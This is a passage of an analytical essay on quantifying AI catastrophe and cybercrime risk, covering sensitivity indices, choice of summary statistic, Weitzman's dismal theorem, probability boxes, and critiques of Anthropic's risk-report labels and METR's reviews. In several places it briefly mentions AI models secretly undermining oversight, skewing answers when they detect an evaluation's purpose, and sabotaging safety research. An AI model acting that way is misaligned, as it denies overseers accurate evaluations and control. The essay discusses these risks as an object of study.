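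The baseline of $102 million is the product of the most likely values of each factor, while the mode of $103 million for current AI is the most likely value of the product, so their closeness doesn't show that current AI makes no difference. Calculated the same way as the baseline, the figure for current AI is about $260 million. The same mismatch makes the chance of success appear to fall from 6.4% in the baseline to a simulated mode of 1.6%, whereas multiplying the most likely values of the steps for current AI gives 11%.

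Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main comparison, which uses simulated means for both settings. By that measure, current AI increases the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing, and saturated AI increases it further.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI seems to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might slow these attackers down or mislead them. But part of the decrease comes from the shape of its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. For example, the baseline range for attackers has a most likely value of 10, but its PERT distribution has a mean of about 18. A symmetric range from 5 to 15 has the same most likely value, but its mean is only 10. An estimator who thinks AI changes nothing, but who leaves out the long upper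 tail, would therefore appear to predict a large fall in crime.

The results also depend on whether human experts or a language model supplied the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted much larger increases in total damage, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with, so their results may well be too low. Murray and colleagues call all the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

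### Which factor causes the uncertainty?

A wide range is more useful if it comes with advice on how to narrow it. To see how much each factor contributes, Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta index. The index compares the distribution of total damage before and after learning one factor's true value:

δ = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | factor = x)| dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of total damage, and f(y | factor = x) is the density once the factor is known to equal x. If learning the factor leaves the distribution unchanged, the index is 0. Suppose damage is equally likely to be low or high, and learning the factor always raises the probability of one or the other to 75%. Each probability changes by 0.25, so the index is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Because the index compares whole distributions, it is the same whether the analyst measures damage in dollars or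 in powers of ten.

Across the nine scenarios, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, and Murray and colleagues concluded that all four contribute similarly. A rough check for ransomware with current AI is to combine the published ranges in the same way as the errors in training compute, assuming the factors are independent and roughly lognormal. This gives a total range of about 200-fold, which matches the simulation.

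| Factor | 95% quantile ÷ 5% quantile | Share of variance (log scale) | Total range if the factor were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 34 | 45% | about 50-fold |
| Number of attackers | 16 | 27% | about 90-fold |
| Attempts per attacker | 8 | 16% | about 130-fold |
| Damage per success (recovery cost only) | 7 | 13% | about 140-fold |

In this scenario, the factors' contributions look less equal than the delta index suggests. The index grows roughly with the square root of a factor's share of the variance, which makes unequal shares look more alike. Better evidence on the chance of success would help most, but even knowing it exactly would leave a 50-fold range.

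Neither calculation captures uncertainty that the model leaves out. The index varies the four factors but keeps the list of scenarios, the families of distributions and the structure of the model fixed. The model assumes that each step of an attack either works or fails, that defenders don't improve their defences in response to AI, and that criminals can always get around an AI model's safeguards. The last two assumptions make the estimates too high, while the limits on extreme damage make them too low. The index doesn't show which effect is larger.

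### Attacks that are not on the list

The nine scenarios came from a much longer list. The method paper's examples of attackers, targets and types of attack can be combined in 560 ways. Murray and colleagues favoured combinations that had been common in the past and removed those that seemed unrealistic. The justification given in the method paper is that, for forecasts of the next 12 months, entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. This reasoning is weaker for the saturated setting, which describes AI that didn't yet exist.

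An unlisted scenario can easily contribute more expected damage than all the listed ones combined. Suppose the listed scenarios have an expected damage of $1 billion a year. A scenario that nobody thought of, with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, would add $5 billion a year to that figure. Improving the estimates for the listed scenarios would not reveal the omission.

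*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that this is the main limit on risk analysis for advanced AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts tend to base their estimates on the first group. To move events out of the third group, the paper proposes that teams regularly write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

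The United States already does something similar for terrorism. A federal programme gives insurers a fictional attack on Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind speed, and asks them to estimate their losses. With that much detail, insurers can work out which properties would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should help because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. They also expect the process to reduce some fears, since spelling out a catastrophe may show that it is implausible. But underwriters normally rely on records of past claims, and there are none for events that have never happened, so the proposal may not produce reliable probabilities. It is a good way to lengthen the list of scenarios, though nobody would know how many were still missing.

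### Open problems from a 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where missing scenarios were also a concern. Murray is a co-author, so the list of problems comes partly from people who build such models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which danger to tackle first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. If the estimates for the listed scenarios are too high, the results may not even be lower bounds.

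Adding parameters makes a model more detailed but also creates more possible correlations. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume that parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But estimating every correlation would require more guesses, which might add more uncertainty than they remove. The models are also static, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

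The inputs to these models are also hard to estimate. Benchmarks can show that an AI has a capability, but not how often criminals will use it or how much harm will result. As more criminals use AI, data on crime without it will become scarce, making the baseline harder to estimate. Language models are a cheap source of estimates, but using them to judge the danger of language models is circular. A model might even give biased answers if it detected the purpose of the questions.

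The hardest problem is validation, because the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened, so there are no records to compare the models with, as there are for floods. Sensitivity analysis can show whether a risk model is stable, but a stable model may still be wrong. Participants in the workshop favoured building several models with different structures and comparing their results. Weather forecasters also combine models, but they can give more weight to those that have predicted well, and models of AI catastrophe have no such record. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may be enough for some decisions. If estimates of yearly damage differ between models, but one safeguard prevents more damage than another in all of them, a company can choose that safeguard without settling the total.

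## Which summary to report, and how to show what it depends on

A ranking is enough to choose between two safeguards, but deciding whether either is worth its price requires a number. The right number to report depends on the decision.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

In the earlier accident example, costs follow a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of $10 million to $1,000 million, so the median cost is $100 million and the mean is $266 million. Suppose an operator has one such accident every year and can prevent it by paying $150 million a year for a safeguard. The operator would buy the safeguard if it relied on the mean but not if it relied on the median.

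The two operators will disagree for a long time about who was right. In 61% of years the accident costs less than 150, and the operator who declined saves money. But some accidents cost 1,000 or more, so declining costs an extra 116 a year on average. The mean is the right statistic here because the operator pays the total, including the very bad years.

Other decisions about the same accidents need other figures.

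| Decision | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard is worth its yearly price | Mean | 266 |
| What to expect in a typical year | Median | 100 |
| How large a fund must be to cover 19 years in 20 | 95% quantile | 1,000 |
| Whether a legal duty that starts at 500 will apply | Probability of exceeding 500 | 12.5% |

Statisticians derive such rules from the penalty for being wrong. The mean minimises the expected penalty if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median does if it is the absolute size of the error. The mode is best only if a near miss is penalised as heavily as a wild one. That is an odd standard for forecasting a date, though the year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode.

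Both of those penalties treat errors in either direction alike. Preparing for a dangerous capability is different, because being a month late is usually much worse than being a month early. If each month has a fixed cost, the best date to be ready by is the quantile:

q = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, q is 10%, so the government should be ready by the date before which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving. A large disagreement about the median can then be irrelevant. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder were more than two years apart, but their 10% quantiles were January and June 2027, so this government would have had to hurry whichever forecast it believed.

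When a legal threshold applies, the summary to report is the probability of violating it, which can't be calculated from the mean alone. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, illustrate this with a rule that a hiring process is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose a screening tool's ratio of lowest to highest selection rate averages 0.85 and varies normally from one use to the next. The tool breaks the rule 16% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.05, and 31% of the time if it is 0.10. If the ratio averages 0.75 instead, the same increase in standard deviation lowers the share of violations from 84% to 69%. In the hiring studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, three-quarters of the results had no estimate of variability, so readers could not have done this calculation.

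Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" has the same weakness. METR calculated a factor of 1.97. If the uncertainty around that figure were as wide as METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a lognormal distribution would give a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

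### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even when the mean is the right summary to report, it may depend almost entirely on events nobody has observed. Suppose that each time a loss grows tenfold, its probability falls tenfold. Losses of 1 to 10 then contribute as much to the mean as losses of 10 to 100, or of a billion to ten billion, so the mean is infinite unless losses have an upper limit.

The next table varies how fast the probability falls and counts the expected loss in units of what the smallest tenfold band contributes.

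| Fall in probability per tenfold rise in loss | Expected loss, up to a million times the smallest | Expected loss, up to a trillion times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 63 | 4,095 |
| 10-fold | 6 | 12 |
| 20-fold | 1.97 | 2.00 |

The cap changes the answer 65-fold in the first row but hardly at all in the last. Data on small and medium losses might not be enough to distinguish a 5-fold fall from a 20-fold one among the largest losses, where there are few observations or none.

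The economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Society can't lose more than everything it has, so the infinity in his theorem comes from the rising value of each dollar as people get poorer. In a standard economic formula, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar becomes worth 100 times as much when consumption falls by 90%, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

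If future growth follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance of more severe collapses falls quickly enough to keep the expected value of one extra guaranteed dollar in the future finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student t. As collapses get more severe, their chance then falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises. The expected value of the extra dollar is therefore infinite, so society should give up almost anything today to provide it.

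Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and he made the answer finite by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be. He complained that this limit and the tail of the distribution then determined the result, yet most cost-benefit analyses of climate policy hardly discussed either.

William Nordhaus, whose climate-economy model was one of the main targets, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He pointed out that the theorem holds only under two special assumptions, that the tail is heavy enough and that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a tiny chance of ruin, but people don't treat the risk from asteroids that way. Nordhaus also argued that a catastrophe in his model required high climate sensitivity, severe damage and a failure of policy all at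 once, and that governments could learn and change course before it happened.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the formula. But the tail still matters when the worst loss is capped at a finite value, as the first row of the table shows. His point about changing course is also less reassuring for a catastrophe that happens quickly. Anyone who reports a mean for a heavy-tailed loss should publish the cap with it, and say how much of the mean comes from losses larger than any in the data.

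### Testing one input, or a whole family of priors

The quickest way to expose an assumption is to change one input at a time and see how far the result moves. With ten inputs, each given a low, central and high value, this takes 21 runs, while trying every combination would take 59,049.

Changing one assumption at a time takes less work because it ignores interactions. Suppose a disaster happens only if two safeguards fail, and the central case assumes that both work. Switching off either one alone still doesn't cause the disaster, so the test ranks both as unimportant. METR's tests of alternative curves had a milder version of this problem. Each change on its own left Opus 4.6's time horizon inside the published interval, but three together put it just outside. Methods that vary everything at once, such as the delta index, avoid this problem but are harder to explain.

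Robust Bayesian analysis does the same for priors. The analyst picks a class of priors, updates each on the data, and reports the range of results. In one popular class, each prior is a mixture that gives most of the weight to a favourite prior and the rest to any distribution.

In the earlier example, a model passed 100 safety tests without a failure, and a uniform prior gave a 91% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses. Suppose the analyst gives the uniform prior only 90% of the weight and allows any distribution for the other 10%.

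The lowest result comes from putting that 10% on a failure rate of exactly zero. A perfect model was certain to pass all 100 tests, whereas the uniform prior gave this only a 1-in-101 chance, so the test results raise the probability of a perfect model from 10% to 92%. The chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses then drops to 7%. If the 10% goes on a failure rate of about 0.65% instead, the chance of a failure rises to nearly 99%. Changing just 10% of the prior can therefore move the answer from 91% to anywhere between 7% and 99%.

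After no failures in 100 tests, the mean failure rate ranges from 0.08% to 1.7%, a 21-fold difference, depending on which prior in this class is used. After ten failures, it ranges only from 9% to 12%.

In a problem this small, the computation is easy, and the hard part is choosing the class of priors. If the class is narrow, the range just reflects the analyst's opinion, and if it is very wide, learning from the tests can become impossible. For example, if the class includes every beta distribution, then however many tests are run, some priors are so concentrated that the results barely change them, and the range stays at 0% to 100%.

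### A probability box from two quantiles

A probability box goes further and bounds every distribution that fits the stated facts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a shape. For the accident costs, the facts are a 5% chance that the cost is below 10 and a 5% chance that it is above 1,000. Suppose the analyst is also sure that the cost lies between 0 and 10,000.

The chance that the cost is below any given value then has a lower and an upper bound:

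- values from 0 to 10: between 0% and 5%
- values from 10 to 1,000: between 5% and 95%
- values from 1,000 to 10,000: between 95% and 100%

These bounds form three boxes when plotted against cost, and any curve that rises through them is allowed. The lowest possible mean is 59, which puts all the probability at the lowest cost in each box, with 5% at 0, 90% at 10 and 5% at 1,000. The highest is about 1,400, with 5% at 10, 90% at 1,000 and 5% at 10,000.

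| What the analyst assumes | Chance that the cost exceeds 500 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The two quantiles and the limits | 5% to 95% | 59 to 1,400 |
| The same, and a median of 100 | 5% to 50% | 100 to 996 |
| A lognormal with the two quantiles | 12.5% | 266 |

The difference between the first row and the last comes from the lognormal assumption. Whether the operator should pay 150 for the safeguard depends on that assumption, because even with a known median, the mean could be above or below 150. At a price of 50, the operator should buy it under every distribution in the box, so the lognormal assumption doesn't affect the decision.

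Without the upper limit of 10,000, the largest possible mean would be infinite, so a probability box has Weitzman's problem too. Boxes also widen quickly when an analyst combines them. If two events each have a 50% chance and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of both is anywhere from 0% to 50%. The bounds are the same for six such steps, as in the models of AI catastrophe, and although they are correct, they won't help anyone who has to set a budget.

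### Publishing every reasonable analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options at each step of the method, runs every combination, and publishes all the results. Five steps with three options each make 243 analyses, which a computer can often run overnight.

One analyst may not think of every reasonable option, so many-analyst studies give the same data to separate teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Any of the teams could have published its result alone, with an ordinary confidence interval.

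This kind of study takes months of skilled work. A multiverse run by one team takes much less, but its results are easy to misread. If 200 of 243 analyses agree, that doesn't mean they have an 82% probability of being right, because someone chose the list of options and many of the 200 may be trivial variations on one another. The range of results is better evidence about which choices matter than about what the true value is. For example, METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, which shows that whether the answer is above or below 2 depends partly on the method.

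### Rules in other fields

Some fields no longer leave these decisions to each analyst. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors a likelihood scale, which attaches a range of probabilities to each phrase, and a separate confidence scale. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its guidance, the panel also asks authors to describe the tails, because unlikely outcomes with severe consequences matter for managing risk.

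The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis is stricter. Assessors must list the uncertainties they can find and quantify the combined effect of as many as possible. They must also describe any they did not quantify, so that readers know which assumptions the numbers depend on.

Both organisations define their words, as does the US intelligence community, but they don't define them in the same way.

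| Phrase | Climate panel | EFSA | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest phrase on the scale | 0–1% | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Definitions don't fully solve the problem, because people ignore the scale. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of the climate panel's sentences took "very likely" to mean much less than the intended 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

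All three scales are too coarse at the low end for catastrophes. The climate panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both a 1-in-200 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance. Aviation regulators use a much lower threshold, and call the failure of an aircraft system "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion or less per hour of flight.

Wilson and colleagues propose that AI evaluators borrow from risk science and rate the knowledge behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak. A sound assessment can still be rated "weak" if the data are poor. The rating is meant to help readers decide whether to wait for more evidence, which a confidence interval can't do when most of the uncertainty is about the model.

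### What "low" meant in Anthropic's risk report

AI companies often publish a word instead of a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web said in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that most news coverage led with that change, but it considered the disclosure in its headline more serious.

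The report supports the rating with a chain of claims, each with its own label. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and says that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%. "Somewhat likely" is on none of the scales, but if it means a little better than even, the chance of unmitigated catastrophic harm could be nearly 5%. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller, since few people would call a 5% risk of catastrophe low, but readers can't tell from the labels alone how much smaller.

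The labels are also hard to combine. Four arguments support the label "very unlikely", but two of them are themselves labelled "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose we start at even odds, and two of the arguments each divide the odds by three while the other two each halve them. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. If they all rely on the same evidence, only the strongest counts, and the probability is 25%. On the climate panel's scale, the first result is "very unlikely" and the second is "unlikely".

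Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that many of Anthropic's arguments rely on the same assumption, that the models can't secretly undermine the company's oversight, and that Anthropic acknowledges in its report that these arguments would fail if the assumption were wrong. He also notes that the claims together imply a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" because of increased uncertainty.

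Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a risk rating if the label describes a mean, and Anthropic defines risk as expected harm. With a lognormal distribution and a median estimate of 1 in 10,000, widening the 90% range from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 100 raises the mean probability of a catastrophe from about 0.03% to about 0.4%. The change from "very low" to "low" could therefore partly reflect more dangerous models and partly reflect Anthropic knowing less than before.

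METR's assessment shows how much a rating of "low" can leave out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

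A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would mislead most readers. Good safeguards may keep a risk low as models improve, but a risk that is low only because the models aren't capable enough will rise, and models have been improving quickly. Using the climate panel's separate scales for likelihood and confidence, METR could have described the risk as low with low confidence, which readers would be unlikely to mistake for an endorsement.

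The review was, in its own words, "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The same thing had happened in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and explained this as meaning that they posed no "significant risk" of contributing "significantly" to a later catastrophe. "Significant" is also undefined. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, METR accepted that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

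Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. If a company gave a number instead of calling a risk "low", outsiders could test whether the parts of its argument are consistent with the overall estimate, and whether that estimate changes in response to new evidence. A number alone wouldn't solve the problem Cotra describes, because there is no record of catastrophes to check it against.

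### Sharp and imprecise probabilities

Philosophers also disagree about whether to give one probability or a range. Wilson and colleagues illustrate what a range might mean with an evaluator who puts the chance of an AI error between 25% and 50%. The evaluator considers an error at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip, and declines to be more exact.

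Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person would never decline both of two bets that together guarantee a profit. Suppose you will be offered two bets about some claim, one immediately after the other. The first costs you $10 if the claim is true and pays you $15 if it is false. The second pays you $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both earns you $5 whether or not the claim is true.

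Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of the two bets, because the first has a positive expected value whenever the probability is below 60%, and the second whenever it is above 40%. For someone whose probability is a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. On the usual view of ranges, people may refuse a bet that might have a negative expected value, so this person may refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5 from taking both. Elga considered several stricter rules that would prevent this and found fault with each.

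Defenders of ranges reply that a person who knows both offers are coming can plan to accept both, and should judge the plan as a whole. This works for bets announced in advance, but it is less helpful to a government that faces decisions one at a time, often without knowing what the next one will be.

Another practical advantage of single numbers is that people can score them. The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, so after enough questions everyone can see who forecasts well. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no continuous single-number score can give the same incentive for ranges of probability. (The problem doesn't arise for a range of dates or costs, which anyone can check against what happened.) Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction, but a forecaster's record on other questions is some guide to how far to trust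 the estimate.

The best argument for ranges is that a single probability can imply more than the evidence supports. A fair coin and a coin of completely unknown bias both seem to deserve a 50% chance of heads, but after one flip lands heads, the fair coin is still at 50%, while a uniform prior on the unknown coin's bias moves it to 67%. The philosopher James M. Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, argues that the evidence doesn't justify a single number for the unknown coin.

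The two coins differ in how far their probabilities would move after another flip. A forecaster can still give a single number and add how far new evidence would move it. "5%, and I would go to 15% if AI agents were caught sabotaging safety research" is more informative than "1% to 20%", because it specifies which evidence would change the forecast, and other people can later check whether the forecaster updated as stated.

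Ranges are still the better way to report disagreement between people, or between defensible methods, and sometimes a range is enough to decide what to do. If a safeguard is worth its price at any probability above 0.5%, someone who puts the risk between 1% and 20% should buy it. If it is worth its price only above 5%, the range doesn't determine whether to buy it. They will then have to act as though the probability were either above or below 5%, and it would be better to say which.
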